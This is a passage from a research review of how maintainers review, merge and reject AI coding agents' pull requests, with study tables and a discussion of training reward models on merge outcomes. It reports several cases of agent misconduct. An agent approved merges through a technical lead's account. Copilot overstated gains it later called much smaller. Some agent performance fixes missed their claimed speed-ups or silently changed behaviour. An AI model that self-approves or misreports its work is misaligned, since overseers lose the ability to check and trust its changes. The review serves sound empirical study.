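More recently, Amplifying sampled 268 agent PRs merged from 30 July to 28 August 2026, all in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. A human reviewer took part in 44% of them. This contradicts the accompanying headline that most merged agent work still passes a human. The headline may be left over from an earlier edition, since it fits a sample of 230 from May and June, in which 55.7% had a human reviewer.

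Amplifying reports that, in the August sample, people reviewed nearly all of Copilot's merged pull requests, while most of Codex's and Devin's had no second reviewer. This is slightly inconsistent with Amplifying's page on Devin, which gives a human review rate of 51.6%, just over half, in the same kind of repository. Across all the repositories in its sample, including small personal ones, Devin's rate was 18.3%.

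Amplifying's *Coding Agents* gives figures for each agent in the earlier sample:

| Agent | Had a human reviewer | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 4.3 hours |
| Copilot | 78.3% | 43 minutes |
| Devin | 41.7% | 17 minutes |
| Codex | 38.7% | 11 minutes |
| Jules | 37.5% | 1.2 hours |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 25 minutes |

With an average of 38 pull requests per agent, a rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the order of the bottom four is unreliable.

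The definition of a reviewer also favours some agents. Amplifying counts any human reviewer other than the pull request's author. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own accounts, so the person who ran them can count as a reviewer. Claude Code and Codex usually work under that person's account, so the same check wouldn't count. This difference could explain part of the gap between Copilot and Codex.

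### Decision times

Short decision times seem to support the view that many agent PRs get little scrutiny. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* found a median of under an hour for Codex, compared with 13 hours for Copilot. But Copilot's figure includes the time it spent writing the code after opening a draft, so the gap exaggerates any difference in how long people spent on review.

Comparing pull requests from a single agent avoids this problem. In Amplifying's sample of 120 merged Devin pull requests from August 2026, the median time to merge was 1.82 hours with a human reviewer and 20 minutes without one. Reviewed pull requests may also have been larger or riskier, and most of the 1.82 hours was probably spent waiting rather than reading. Still, the gap suggests that when a pull request is merged within minutes, often nobody else has looked at the change.

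Agarwal and colleagues found that the median time to merge an agent PR rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026, as the share without a review fell. Human PRs also slowed, from about five hours to eight, so more review of agents' work can't fully explain the slowdown.

### Merges after someone repaired the code

The best evidence on how often agents' code is revised before a merge is *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, which examined 567 Claude Code pull requests from February to April 2025 in 157 projects with at least ten stars. Maintainers merged 475, and 261 of those (54.9%) were unchanged, meaning they contained only one commit. The share was similar for human pull requests by the same developers (58.5%).

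The other 214 had commits added after the first submission. The researchers read these commits and sorted them by purpose, allowing more than one purpose per pull request. Bug fixes appeared in 47.7%, documentation in 29.0%, refactoring (restructuring code without changing its behaviour) in 27.1%, style corrections in 23.4% and tests in 16.4%.

In the median revised pull request, later commits changed 94% as many lines as the agent's original submission. In one project, Claude Code had written code that only gave a warning when certain file operations failed. A later commit made the program stop instead, so that it wouldn't continue with corrupted data.

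Somebody or something found a bug in at least 102 of the 475 merged pull requests (21%) before the merge, which is good evidence that those changes were checked. Other revisions added a feature beyond the original request or did routine chores, such as updating a version number, rather than correcting a mistake.

It is also unclear who made the corrections. Later commits listed Claude as a co-author in 88 of the 214 revised pull requests (41.1%). In those, a person may have found the bug and told Claude to fix it, or Claude may have found it while running the tests. The other 126 did not credit Claude, but developers can turn that attribution off. Commits under a person's name are also weak evidence of human work, since Chung and Hassan found that the first commit on at least 95.6% of Codex and Claude Code pull requests came from an account they classified as human.

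When someone fixes a bug in an agent's pull request before the maintainer accepts it, the merge is hard to use as a judgment of the agent's code. Giving the original submission full credit in training rewards the agent for the bug. If the final version is used instead, the model may learn from better code, but the merge no longer measures what the agent could do by itself.

Keeping only the pull requests that were merged unchanged doesn't solve the problem either. It would discard 45% of the merged examples in this study, including every one in which a later commit fixed a bug. The remaining examples would include both code that needed no corrections and code that nobody examined closely enough to correct.

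### Checks that happen before the pull request

All these figures may leave out checks that the person who ran the agent made before opening the pull request. That person could have read every line, tried the program on their own computer and rejected three earlier attempts. Public data would show only a pull request that its author merged a few minutes later with no discussion.

This objection is serious, especially for Codex, because a person has to approve its work before the pull request exists. Developers also merge plenty of their own code without a review. But a developer who wrote a change by hand has at least thought about each line, whereas someone can merge an agent's change without reading any of it.

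Some evidence suggests that people choose which changes to examine. Among projects that merged some pull requests without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 41% of their refactoring and 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by humans, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type of change. Maintainers may be focusing their reviews on the changes they consider risky, which would be more reassuring than skipping reviews at random.

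The share of agent PRs that went unread could therefore be far lower than the 84% for which Duma and colleagues found no human reviewer, and nobody can calculate it from GitHub's public records. Private records may not settle the question either. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) matched one company's GitHub data with its saved agent sessions and found that, for 71 of 263 merges, an agent had submitted the only approval through the technical lead's account, with no record of whether the lead had made the decision.

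## Why are agent pull requests rejected?

Researchers who read rejected agent pull requests by hand found that the agent or its code had clearly failed in only 26% to 36% of them. Many of the others duplicated existing work or sat untouched until someone closed them, and between a third and a half had no visible reason for rejection. Those pull requests date from 2025. Since then, more maintainers have begun rejecting contributions because of who sent them or because AI wrote them, so a rejection is now probably even weaker evidence about the code.

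### Failures, workflow causes and silence

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* tries to separate rejections caused by bad code from those with other causes. The study started with 11,048 decided agent PRs in repositories with at least 500 stars and dropped 1,249 that only bots had reviewed. It then sampled 717 of the rest, of which maintainers had rejected 353 and merged 364. Two annotators read each pull request independently and agreed closely about the rejections, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

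The annotators recorded an agent failure if tests or other checks failed, or if a reviewer wrote that the change didn't work. They recorded this for 126 rejections (35.7%). Another 110 (31.2%) had a workflow cause, such as the pull request being a duplicate, replaced by a newer change, inactive, or opened only as a test. For the remaining 117 (33.1%), the annotators found no reason in the comments, the CI results or the circumstances of the closure.

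The 35.7% share of agent failures is a minimum, because some of the silent rejections must have involved bad code too. If all of them did, the share would be 69%.

The mix differs a lot between agents:

| Agent | Rejections read | Agent failure | Workflow cause | No visible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 153 | 24.2% | 45.1% | 30.7% |
| Codex | 113 | 47.8% | 16.8% | 35.4% |
| Copilot | 57 | 33.3% | 29.8% | 36.8% |
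| Cursor | 22 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 27.3% |
| Claude Code | 8 | 12.5% | 50.0% | 37.5% |

(The last two rows rest on too few pull requests to mean much.)

These differences undermine comparisons based on merge rates. Maintainers rejected 46% of Devin's pull requests in this dataset and 29% of Codex's, but nearly all of that 17-point gap comes from rejections with a workflow cause. Multiplying each agent's rejection rate by the share of its rejections that were clear failures gives a failure rate of about 11% of all pull requests for Devin and 14% for both Codex and Copilot. If every silent rejection were also due to a failure, the rates would be 25% for Devin, 24% for Codex and 29% for Copilot.

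The 364 merges have a similar problem, because the annotators saw no feedback loop in 288 of them (79.1%), meaning no reviewer had prompted a revision or added commits. The agent revised its work after a reviewer's feedback in 28 merges (7.7%), and a reviewer committed changes directly in another 28, so reviewers visibly helped with 15.4% of the merges. The other 20 were unclear. Reviewers mostly dealt with missing tests, CI settings and project conventions, and seldom with the core of the change.

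Almost all of this help went to Copilot and Devin. Reviewers took part in 29 of Copilot's 49 merges (59%) and 25 of Devin's 107 (23%), but only 1 of Codex's 167, 1 of Cursor's 33 and none of Claude Code's 8. Codex's users can ask for corrections before the pull request exists, so its low count doesn't show that its code needed less help.

The 15.4% is also much lower than the 45% reported in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*. That paper counted merged Claude Code pull requests that had later commits by anyone, for any purpose.

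### Two taxonomies of rejection

Ehsani and colleagues sorted rejections into finer categories. They sampled 600 rejected pull requests from AIDev-pop, spread across the five agents. Of these, 38 were no longer on GitHub, and they assigned each of the remaining 562 a primary reason for rejection.

The largest group, 228 of the original 600 pull requests (38%), had no meaningful human involvement before closure. The study calls these abandoned. Another 188 (31%) were unsuitable for the project. Of these, 142 were duplicates and 24 proposed features the maintainers didn't want. Others contained only setup or test changes, misdescribed the task or targeted the wrong branch.

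Problems with the code accounted for 133 rejections (22%). In 99 of these, the change failed the project's builds or tests. Only 19 had an incorrect implementation and 15 an incomplete one. In the last 13 rejections (2%), the agent ignored a reviewer's instructions or ran into licensing rules, such as a requirement to sign a contributor agreement.

The two annotators reached a kappa of 0.55 on their first 50 pull requests, which rose to 0.91 after they discussed their disagreements and revised the categories. Each then labelled another 250 alone, so most of the sample has only one person's label. Some pull requests could easily have been put in a different category. For example, the study lists one that a maintainer called "already superseded" as an unwanted feature, but it sounds more like a duplicate.

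The same study also found that, across all of AIDev-pop, unmerged pull requests tended to be larger and to fail more checks than merged ones. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge, which would reduce an 80% chance to 77%. That is a weak association for something as basic as a failing build, though a failing check doesn't always mean that the change is broken.

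*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) examines bug fixes, partly because they might give clearer results, since a fix either restores the correct behaviour or doesn't. In AIDev-pop, maintainers rejected 46.41% of fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code (1,497 of 3,225).

That rate is high partly because the study excluded Codex, and maintainers merged 82% of Codex's fixes. The study left Codex out because Codex's contribution to a fix could not be reliably identified. The 3,225 also appears to include only decided pull requests, which would raise the rate too, since the counts that Ehsani and colleagues give for the same four agents add up to 3,768 fixes.

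The researchers read 306 of the rejected fixes and found no clear reason for 151 of them (49.3%). These are the causes they identified most often in the rest:

| Cause | Rejected fixes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed automatically after a period of inactivity | 53 | 17.3% |
| Agent crashed, became unreachable or produced no usable output | 23 | 7.5% |
| CI failure | 21 | 6.9% |
| Another change replaced it | 18 | 5.9% |
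| Incorrect fix | 17 | 5.6% |
| Someone solved the problem another way | 8 | 2.6% |

Even among bug fixes, the researchers could attribute only 53 rejections (17%) to the implementation or to technical problems. In one case, a developer gave up on a pull request because Devin had stopped responding. That is a product failure, but a model can't learn to write better code from it.

The rejected fixes received about as many comments as the merged ones, which had a median of two. Among fixes rejected because of their implementation, the median change was 103 lines long. Some of these decisions therefore took a fair amount of reading.

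### Why the shares differ

The three studies look more alike when their categories are matched. The shares below are calculated from the studies' counts and exclude the 38 pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues could no longer open.

| | *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | Ehsani and colleagues | Abujadallah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejections read | 353 | 562 | 306 |
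| Agent or its code failed | 35.7% | 26.0% | 25.8% |
| Duplicate, unwanted or other project reason | 31.2%, including inactivity | 33.5% | 7.5% |
| Inactivity | in the row above | in the row below | 17.3% |
| No review or no visible reason | 33.1% | 40.6%, including inactivity | 49.3% |

Much of the disagreement is about how to classify inactivity. When a pull request sits for weeks and a bot closes it, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* records a workflow cause. Ehsani and colleagues would usually call it abandoned, and Abujadallah and colleagues say the fix lost its relevance. None of these labels explains why nobody responded. The maintainer may have been on holiday, or looked at the change and decided it wasn't worth an answer.

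The samples differ too. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* removed pull requests that only bots had reviewed, which would tend to leave more cases with a stated reason. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* mentions another taxonomy, applied by a language model, in which functional failures dominated among rejected pull requests with review comments. People are more likely to comment when they have something to say about the code, so any study that selects pull requests with comments will find technical reasons more often.

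The gap in duplicates is harder to explain. Duplicates made up 25% of the rejections that Ehsani and colleagues could read, but only 6% of the rejected bug fixes had been replaced by another change. The annotators' judgement may explain the difference, because agreement between the two people who labelled the bug fixes had a kappa of 0.605, and a third person had to settle 93 of the 306 cases. The missing Codex pull requests probably aren't the cause, since Codex had few workflow rejections.

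In all three studies, a large share of rejections had no recoverable reason, and Qi and colleagues found the same for 61% of rejected performance changes. Pull requests that aren't rejected can also receive no comments. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) collected 4,762 uncommented agent pull requests from popular Python repositories alone.

### "AI slop"

The three taxonomies cover a period when agent PRs were still new. Maintainers have since started to sort contributions by whether they look like "AI slop", meaning low-quality material mass-produced with AI.

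Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests whose title or label contained "slop" or a similar term. Removing false matches by hand left 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories. The monthly count was 5 or lower in most months before September 2025, reached 50 that October and peaked at 342 in May 2026. It was still 335 in July, when the data end.

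Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests (0.6%) and left 27 open. They or their bots closed most of the rest within hours, with a median of about six and a half hours. The low merge rate is to be expected, because maintainers usually apply the label to pull requests they have decided to refuse. The speed is more informative, because it suggests that maintainers often recognise these pull requests by their general appearance, without testing the code.

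Only 13.9% of the senders disclosed using AI when they opened the pull request, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. Just 4.1% protested against the label or the closure. This could mean the maintainers were usually right, or that people who send pull requests in bulk don't return to argue.

Raskin and colleagues write that most of the pull requests had no stated reason, but their table lists only 439 of 1,779, about a quarter, as unspecified. The table seems to be incomplete, because its entries add up to only 1,760 even though one pull request could have several reasons. The true share without a stated reason is therefore uncertain. Two projects, Click and Hugging Face's Transformers, supply 42% of the dataset and 339 of the 439 unspecified cases.

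Where maintainers did give reasons, many had little to do with whether the code worked:

| Maintainer's reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| Changes made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
| "Looks AI", with nothing more specific | 117 |
| No added value | 92 |
| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 |
| Sender's profile | 82 |
| Duplicate | 76 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 |
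| Incorrect fix | 64 |
| Build failure | 42 |

Bots closed or flagged another 54 pull requests for looking AI-generated and 79 for breaking guidelines. One bot that the Transformers project uses lists a new GitHub account as a common reason for flagging a pull request.

This dataset can't show what share of all agent PRs are slop, because it includes only projects that use the word "slop", and some senders may have been inexperienced people who wrote the code themselves. Part of the rise since 2025 may also be due to the word becoming more common. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* gives a much higher figure, 25% of incoming pull requests, but this is a survey estimate. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports from the same survey that large projects are hit hardest and that their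 maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern.

Some evidence suggests that the flood of AI-written pull requests has changed how maintainers treat unfamiliar contributors in general. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used the earlier history of 294 widely used projects to estimate how many pull requests they would have received after the start of 2025, and what share would have been merged, if nothing had changed. The actual number of pull requests was higher than estimated and the merge rate was lower. For people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18.18% below the estimate. The method can't separate the effect of AI from other changes in 2025, or show whether one-time contributors sent worse code or maintainers became less patient with them. In either case, the same patch from an unknown contributor may now be less likely to be merged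 than in 2024.

### Rules about who may contribute

GitHub has given maintainers several ways to refuse contributions before reading them. In February 2026, it added settings that turn pull requests off or restrict them to a project's collaborators (GitHub, 2026). In June, it let maintainers cap how many pull requests a user without write access can have open at once (GitHub, 2026). Drafts don't count towards the cap, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. In August, GitHub let organisations apply a cap to all their repositories (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

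According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, a pull request that an agent opens counts towards the limit of the person behind it. Contributors who reach the limit have to close or merge one pull request before they can open another. Since people without write access can't merge their own pull requests, some will close a good one to make room for one they care about more, and GitHub will record it as closed without merging. The limits probably also improve the pull requests that maintainers receive, because contributors have to choose their best work. A maintainer of AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, told GitHub that the limits had made his team want to review pull requests again.

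GitHub also planned automatic exemptions based on who sent the pull request. Contributors would be exempt if they had an earlier merge in the project, an old enough account or membership of the organisation.

Some projects have gone further. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (June 2026) announced that Godot, a widely used game engine, would ban autonomous agents and any substantial AI-written code. Anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests also needs permission before proposing a new feature. The Foundation's main reasons were that it has too few reviewers, and that reviewing is worthwhile partly because it teaches people who may later become maintainers, whereas a language model doesn't learn from a reviewer's comments. If a company trained its models on Godot's reviews, the models might learn a little from them, but Godot still wouldn't gain new maintainers.

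*PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes how Flue, a framework for building agents, automatically closes every outside pull request and turns it into an issue or a discussion, so the merge rate for outsiders is zero however good their code is. The drawing library tldraw also refuses outside pull requests.

The tldraw case shows that a pull request can deserve rejection even when the agent follows the issue exactly, because the issue may be wrong. According to the analyst firm RedMonk, tldraw's founder, Steve Ruiz, had used AI to write issues for the project, and some described problems that the AI had made up. Contributors passed those issues to their own AI tools, which produced matching pull requests.

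These strict projects are not typical. Rudra (2026) notes in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that 35% of the projects in the Linux Foundation's survey have a formal policy that permits AI contributions. The variety in policies makes training a model harder, because the same pull request would break one project's rules and be welcome in another.

### Maintainers with their own agents

Some maintainers now prefer to have their own agents write the fix. By late June 2026, Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests. Vercel set up agents that reproduce a reported bug, write a fix and review it before handing it to a person. MacManus reports Vercel's claim that, four weeks later, these agents were writing 25% to 35% of the project's merged pull requests and closing 70% to 80% of its issues.

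A Vercel engineer explained that the team trusts an agent whose prompt it has tuned and whose record it knows, and that other projects should consider not relying on community agents. Vercel's *Building a software factory for AI SDK* says that the amount of human review should depend on the risk of the change, and that outside contributions are riskier because they may not fit the project's goals.

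The Astro web framework project uses agents mainly for triage. Cloudflare's *How we built a software factory* describes a pipeline that reads each bug report, reproduces the bug in a sandbox, looks for the cause and publishes a trial version so the person who reported the bug can check the fix.

If more projects work this way, an outside pull request will increasingly serve as a bug report with a suggested fix. The maintainers' agent may write its own version, and somebody then closes the original as superseded. Even among pull requests that maintainers had labelled as slop, Raskin and colleagues found 12 such cases, in which the maintainer moved part of the change to a new pull request. GitHub records a rejection for the outsider's agent and a merge for the maintainers' agent, although the idea came from the outsider's agent.

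### Maintainers who see better work

Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal emulator library SwiftTerm, is grateful that users who once sent only a bug report now send a detailed patch. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that about 80% of the library's pull requests now involve AI. The first AI fixes he saw, mostly in other people's copies of the project, treated symptoms and weren't worth merging. He writes that over the past year the fixes have gone from wrong or lazy to roughly right.

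He still expects the first version to need work. Before reading a patch closely, he has Claude and ChatGPT review it, and he says they regularly find design flaws and side effects that would take him hours to trace. He passes the results to the contributor. If the contributor has disappeared and the bug matters, he cleans up the code and merges it himself.

This is one experienced maintainer's account of one library, and he pays for strong reviewing models that many volunteers can't afford. But the improvement he describes is plausible, since coding models got much better over the same period. Slop counts would miss it because good AI contributions aren't labeled.

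De Icaza also had a small bug fix of his own rejected by Godot under its AI policy, after he disclosed that AI had helped to write it. His team had already used the fix in production. He argues that such policies punish honesty, since contributors who don't disclose their use of AI can get the same code accepted. Training a model on these outcomes would likewise give it a higher reward for the same code if it left out the disclosure.

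Godot's position is also reasonable. Its reviewers can't tell in advance which contributors are like de Icaza and which will paste every review comment into a chatbot, and finding out takes up the time that the rule is meant to save.

### What a model could learn from a rejection

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* counts at least 31% of rejections as having a workflow cause and no sign that the code was bad. These rejections can mislead a reward model trained on merge outcomes. Suppose the model gives a correct fix a 90% chance of being merged. If the maintainer merges it, the penalty is $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.11. If the maintainer closes it because someone else sent the same fix an hour earlier, the penalty is $-\log 0.1$, or about 2.3. The rejection therefore changes the model much more than the merge would, and wrongly lowers its estimate for correct code.

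Fine-tuning only on merged pull requests avoids most of this harm, at the cost of losing some good examples.

Some workflow rejections can teach an agent better behaviour, such as searching for an existing pull request before starting work or keeping its changes small. To learn to avoid duplicates, the agent would need training data that includes the other pull requests open at the time, because a duplicate's code alone doesn't distinguish it from an original. Rejection of a duplicate also reflects code quality if someone asked two agents for the same fix and merged the better one.

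Filtering for rejections with a clear technical fault leaves little that a developer couldn't learn elsewhere. Three-quarters of the code problems that Ehsani and colleagues found were CI failures, which automated tests report without a maintainer's help. Only 34 of the 562 rejections in their study (6%) were mainly due to an incorrect or incomplete implementation. Among the rejected bug fixes, 31 of 306 (10%) had a problem with the implementation.

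Those few are valuable because maintainers can find faults in patches that pass every test. The rejections without an explanation must contain more of them, but the maintainers left no record of their judgement. A developer could still run the rejected code to find out whether it worked, as researchers have done for some performance fixes.

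## Does merged agent code do what it claims?

Merged agent code often does what it claims, but a merge is weak evidence that it does. Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged agent PRs that were supposed to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, three fell short of what they claimed, and nine made no significant difference or made the code slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that their tests didn't cover. Larger studies have tracked how often people had to repair merged code over weeks or months, and their results conflict on whether agents' code does worse than humans'.

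### Finding the performance fixes

Performance fixes suit this kind of study because anyone can test the main claim by timing the code before and after the change. Qi and colleagues started with 71,677 agent PRs from repositories with more than 100 stars. They scored each title and description with a text filter. It used 80 patterns that earlier researchers developed to find reports of slow software, such as "takes too long", and some new ones for words that appear in fixes, such as "memoize". This left 7,660 candidates.

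Two language models then labelled every candidate and a third settled their disagreements, leaving 1,613. Two researchers independently labelled each of those, with a third settling disagreements, and confirmed 1,262 performance fixes in 582 repositories. To qualify, a pull request's main change had to remove an inefficiency from the product itself, so speeding up the project's CI didn't count. Checks on the discarded pull requests suggest that the filter missed about a tenth of the real fixes.

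Maintainers had merged 625 of the 1,262 and rejected 480, and the other 157 were still open.

### Re-running merged fixes

The researchers picked 30 of the 216 merged fixes that changed a test file, choosing ones they could build and run without a network, a graphics card, a database or a user interface. For each fix, they measured the code from just before and just after the merge at three workload sizes. They ran each version 12 times at each size, alternating between the two so that changes in the machine's speed would affect both.

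A fix counted as doing what it claimed if it reduced the median running time at the largest workload by at least 5% and the reduction was statistically significant. If the pull request claimed a specific speed-up, the confidence interval for the measured speed-up also had to reach the claimed figure.

Of the nine fixes that failed outright, six showed no gain of at least 5% and three were slower. Ten fixes came with a specific claimed speedup. Four of them reached it when measured, and another three were faster, but by less than claimed. That means seven in ten were improvements, the same proportion as among the 20 fixes with no claimed figure.

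The result often depended on the workload. Eight fixes were slower than the old code at one of the three sizes. In java-util, a Java library, an agent replaced a linear scan of a map's keys with a binary search. The binary search was 9% slower with the four keys in the pull request's test and 4.8 times faster with 600. It also failed to find a key that had been inserted in descending order, a bug the project later fixed.

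To find such problems, the researchers generated tests for every changed line and ran them on both versions. The outputs differed in 24 of the 30 fixes. In ten of these, the difference was intended or harmless; for example, a parser now reported an error where the old one hung. In the other 14, the pull request's description didn't mention the change. Ten of those 14 failed or gave a different result on inputs that the function was meant to handle. For example, a change to a permission check could deny access that a user's role should have inherited.

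The tests that came with the fixes would rarely have revealed any of this. Of the 28 fixes whose tests could run on the old code, 17 had tests that passed there too, so those tests would have passed whether or not the fix worked. Only two of the 30 fixes had tests that failed on the old code because it was slow. Four had tests that failed on the merged code.

Sometimes the fault was visible in the diff. Codex wrote a change to wavesurfer.js, an audio player, that was meant to store a spectrogram's frequency data so zooming wouldn't recalculate it. The new code checks whether it has already stored the data but never records that it has, so it recalculates the frequencies every time it draws decoded audio. The project's owner merged the 19-line change four minutes after opening the pull request.

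These 30 fixes aren't a random sample of merged agent code. Even if they were, the true share of fixes that do what they claim could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. Qi and colleagues also warn that their selection favoured small, self-contained fixes, whose gains disappear most easily, so the failure rate may be lower for performance fixes in general. Performance is also an unusual kind of task, because a maintainer can't see that a function is 20% faster in the way they can often see that a button now works.

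### Re-running rejected fixes

The same study also re-ran rejected fixes, using a less resource-intensive method. The researchers sampled 30 whose pull requests reported a measurement. Seven couldn't run because they needed a live database or a very large build. For the other 23, a Claude Opus agent built the code with and without the fix and timed each version three times, without being told that maintainers had rejected the fix. In 16 cases, the agent had to make up the workload.

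A claim held up if the measured speed-up $r_m$ reached at least half of the claimed improvement $r_c$:

$$r_m - 1 \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(r_c - 1)$$

A fix described as making the code three times as fast therefore had to make it at least twice as fast. If the pull request included no number, a speed-up of 1.2 times was enough.

Six of the 23 claims held up, four held up partly and 13 failed. Of the failures, six made the code slower, five had no measurable effect, one crashed, and one didn't contain the change described. A fix to the database engine Opteryx made a 1,000-row query 80 times slower. For an add-on to the 3D program Blender, the agent took its "before" and "after" measurements on the same branch, so they didn't show the effect of the change.

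Maintainers had also rejected some real improvements. One fix cut memory allocations from 218 to 27 per operation, and another removed a loop that made 20,000 unnecessary browser calls when a page loaded.

Qi and colleagues advise against concluding that maintainers can tell which fixes work because 18 of 30 merged fixes passed, compared with 6 of 23 rejected ones. They chose the two groups differently, measured them differently and applied different pass marks, and the agent-built workloads may not match how people use the software. The gap could come from the method or from good judgement by maintainers.

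A measured speed-up doesn't prove that a fix is worth merging, either. In one rejected pull request, Copilot cut a module's loading time from about 170 milliseconds to 13 by postponing some slow imports until the first initialisation command. The maintainer replied that "there is always an INIT", so every session would still run the slow imports a moment later.

Maintainers seldom ask for this kind of evidence. Reviewers requested a measurement in 13 of the 480 rejected pull requests. When one reviewer asked Copilot what a caching change would save in practice, Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described".

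### What predicted a merge

The strongest predictor that Qi and colleagues found of whether maintainers would merge a performance fix was the share of other agent PRs merged in the repository before the fix arrived. Maintainers accepted 33% of the fixes in repositories where that share was at most 40%, and 84% where it was more than about 90%.

The particular agent's record in the repository showed a similar pattern:

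| Agent's earlier pull requests in the repository | Performance fixes accepted |
|---|---|
| None in the data | 37% |
| Some, but none merged | 31% |
| 1 to 4 merged | 51% |
| 5 to 19 merged | 58% |
| 20 or more merged | 70% |

Evidence attached to a fix made no detectable difference to whether maintainers accepted it. They accepted 55% of fixes that changed tests, 58% of those that didn't, and 51% of those with a performance test or benchmark. Rejected fixes reported a measurement more often than accepted ones (20% against 15%), but this difference was no longer significant after accounting for which agent wrote the fix.

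Within each of three agents, Copilot, Devin and Codex, merged and rejected fixes didn't differ in description length or in their use of bullet points, bold text and promotional language. Pooling the agents' data can mislead because Copilot and Devin write long descriptions and have low acceptance rates, while Codex writes about 40 words and has a high one. In the pooled data, rejected fixes had a median description length of 271 words, compared with 97 for merged ones.

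The researchers then added these features to a statistical model in stages and measured the fit at each stage with McFadden's pseudo $R^2$, which is zero for a model with no predictors. The basic features of the fix and the repository gave a value of 0.053. Adding the agent's identity and writing style raised it to 0.119, and adding the shape of the patch and the coded signs of extra machinery raised it to 0.145. Adding the repository's history with agents produced the largest increase, to 0.232.

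Maintainer prejudice isn't the only possible explanation for this. A project that has merged 20 of Copilot's pull requests may have learned which tasks suit Copilot. People who run Codex, Cursor or Claude Code usually merge the resulting pull requests themselves, so a high merge rate can partly reflect one person's habits.

Still, one pull request can be closed and another merged when both make the same change. In crewAI, a framework for building agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some text in a prompt. The pull request got an automated review but no approval, and Devin closed it for inactivity eight days later. Four weeks after that, a human developer opened a pull request that deleted the same two lines. Another contributor approved it in seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. Qi and colleagues found that two more of Devin's performance fixes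 in crewAI stalled in the same way.

One property of the code did matter consistently. The deleted-line share is the fraction of changed lines that a patch removes:

$$d = \frac{\text{lines deleted}}{\text{lines added} + \text{lines deleted}}$$

Deleted lines make up about 50% of the changed lines in a patch that rewrites code in place, and 0% in one that only adds code. The typical share was 26% for merged fixes and 15% for rejected ones. Merged fixes also had the higher share within each of Copilot, Codex and Devin, and in 50 of the 74 repositories that had both merged and rejected fixes. In the full model, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share multiplied the odds of a merge by about 1.3, which would raise a 57% chance to roughly 63%.

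For example, one merged fix replaced a repeated call with a shared one in many places, adding 32 lines and deleting 30. A rejected fix of about the same size added a new file and a caching layer around existing code. The share of deleted lines had no detectable effect in repositories that rarely merged agents' work, so a tidy patch doesn't seem to help much there.

Some evidence suggests that the code matters in ways the share of deleted lines doesn't capture. The researchers gave a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of fixes, one merged and one rejected, each pair by the same agent in the same repository, and hid the outcomes. The model picked the merged fix in 33 pairs, whereas choosing by deleted-line share would have picked it in only 24. The reasons it gave were mostly readability, modest claims and avoiding unnecessary complexity. But the model may have seen these public pull requests in training,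 and review had already improved some of the merged fixes.

Nobody has tested whether fixes that delete more lines also work better. Maintainers could sensibly prefer them anyway, since they leave less code to look after.

### New problems in merged bug fixes

Bug fixes are much more common than performance fixes, but harder to check in bulk because each one needs its own test. Instead of testing each fix, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran SonarQube, a tool that looks for known problem patterns without executing the code, on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python repositories with more than 100 stars. They compared each project before and after the merge to identify new issues.

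By their counts, 190 of the fixes (16%) introduced at least one new issue. The share was 13% for Codex, 21% for Copilot, 23% for Cursor and 26% for Devin. It was 53% for Claude Code, but that was only 8 of 15 fixes. The agents differed much less in issues per changed line, so most of the differences between them came from some agents writing larger patches. A single Cursor fix accounted for 233 of that agent's 331 issues.

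About 89% of the 1,190 new issues were "code smells", such as repeated text or overcomplicated functions, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. SonarQube classified only 48 as bugs. The most common bug was calling a function with the wrong number of arguments, which usually crashes a Python program when it reaches that line.

Cynthia and colleagues conclude that a merge alone isn't enough to indicate quality. Their data fit that view, but they looked only at merged fixes, so they can't show whether rejected ones were worse. They also didn't compare the fixes with human ones, and SonarQube can't detect whether a fix repaired the intended bug.

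*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) did compare agents with people, by searching their pull requests for risky patterns such as passwords written into the code. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of agent pull requests and 4.6% of human ones. Claude Code was again the exception, at 9.5%, though its typical pull request was several times larger than that of any other group. These figures include pull requests that maintainers rejected.

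### Follow-up fixes

Another way to judge a merged change is to check whether it later needed a fix. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) collected 6,774 agent PRs and 5,044 human PRs, all merged, from repositories with at least 500 stars. They then looked for later PRs labelled as fixes that merged within 30 days and changed at least one of the same files, ignoring files that almost every change touches, such as changelogs.

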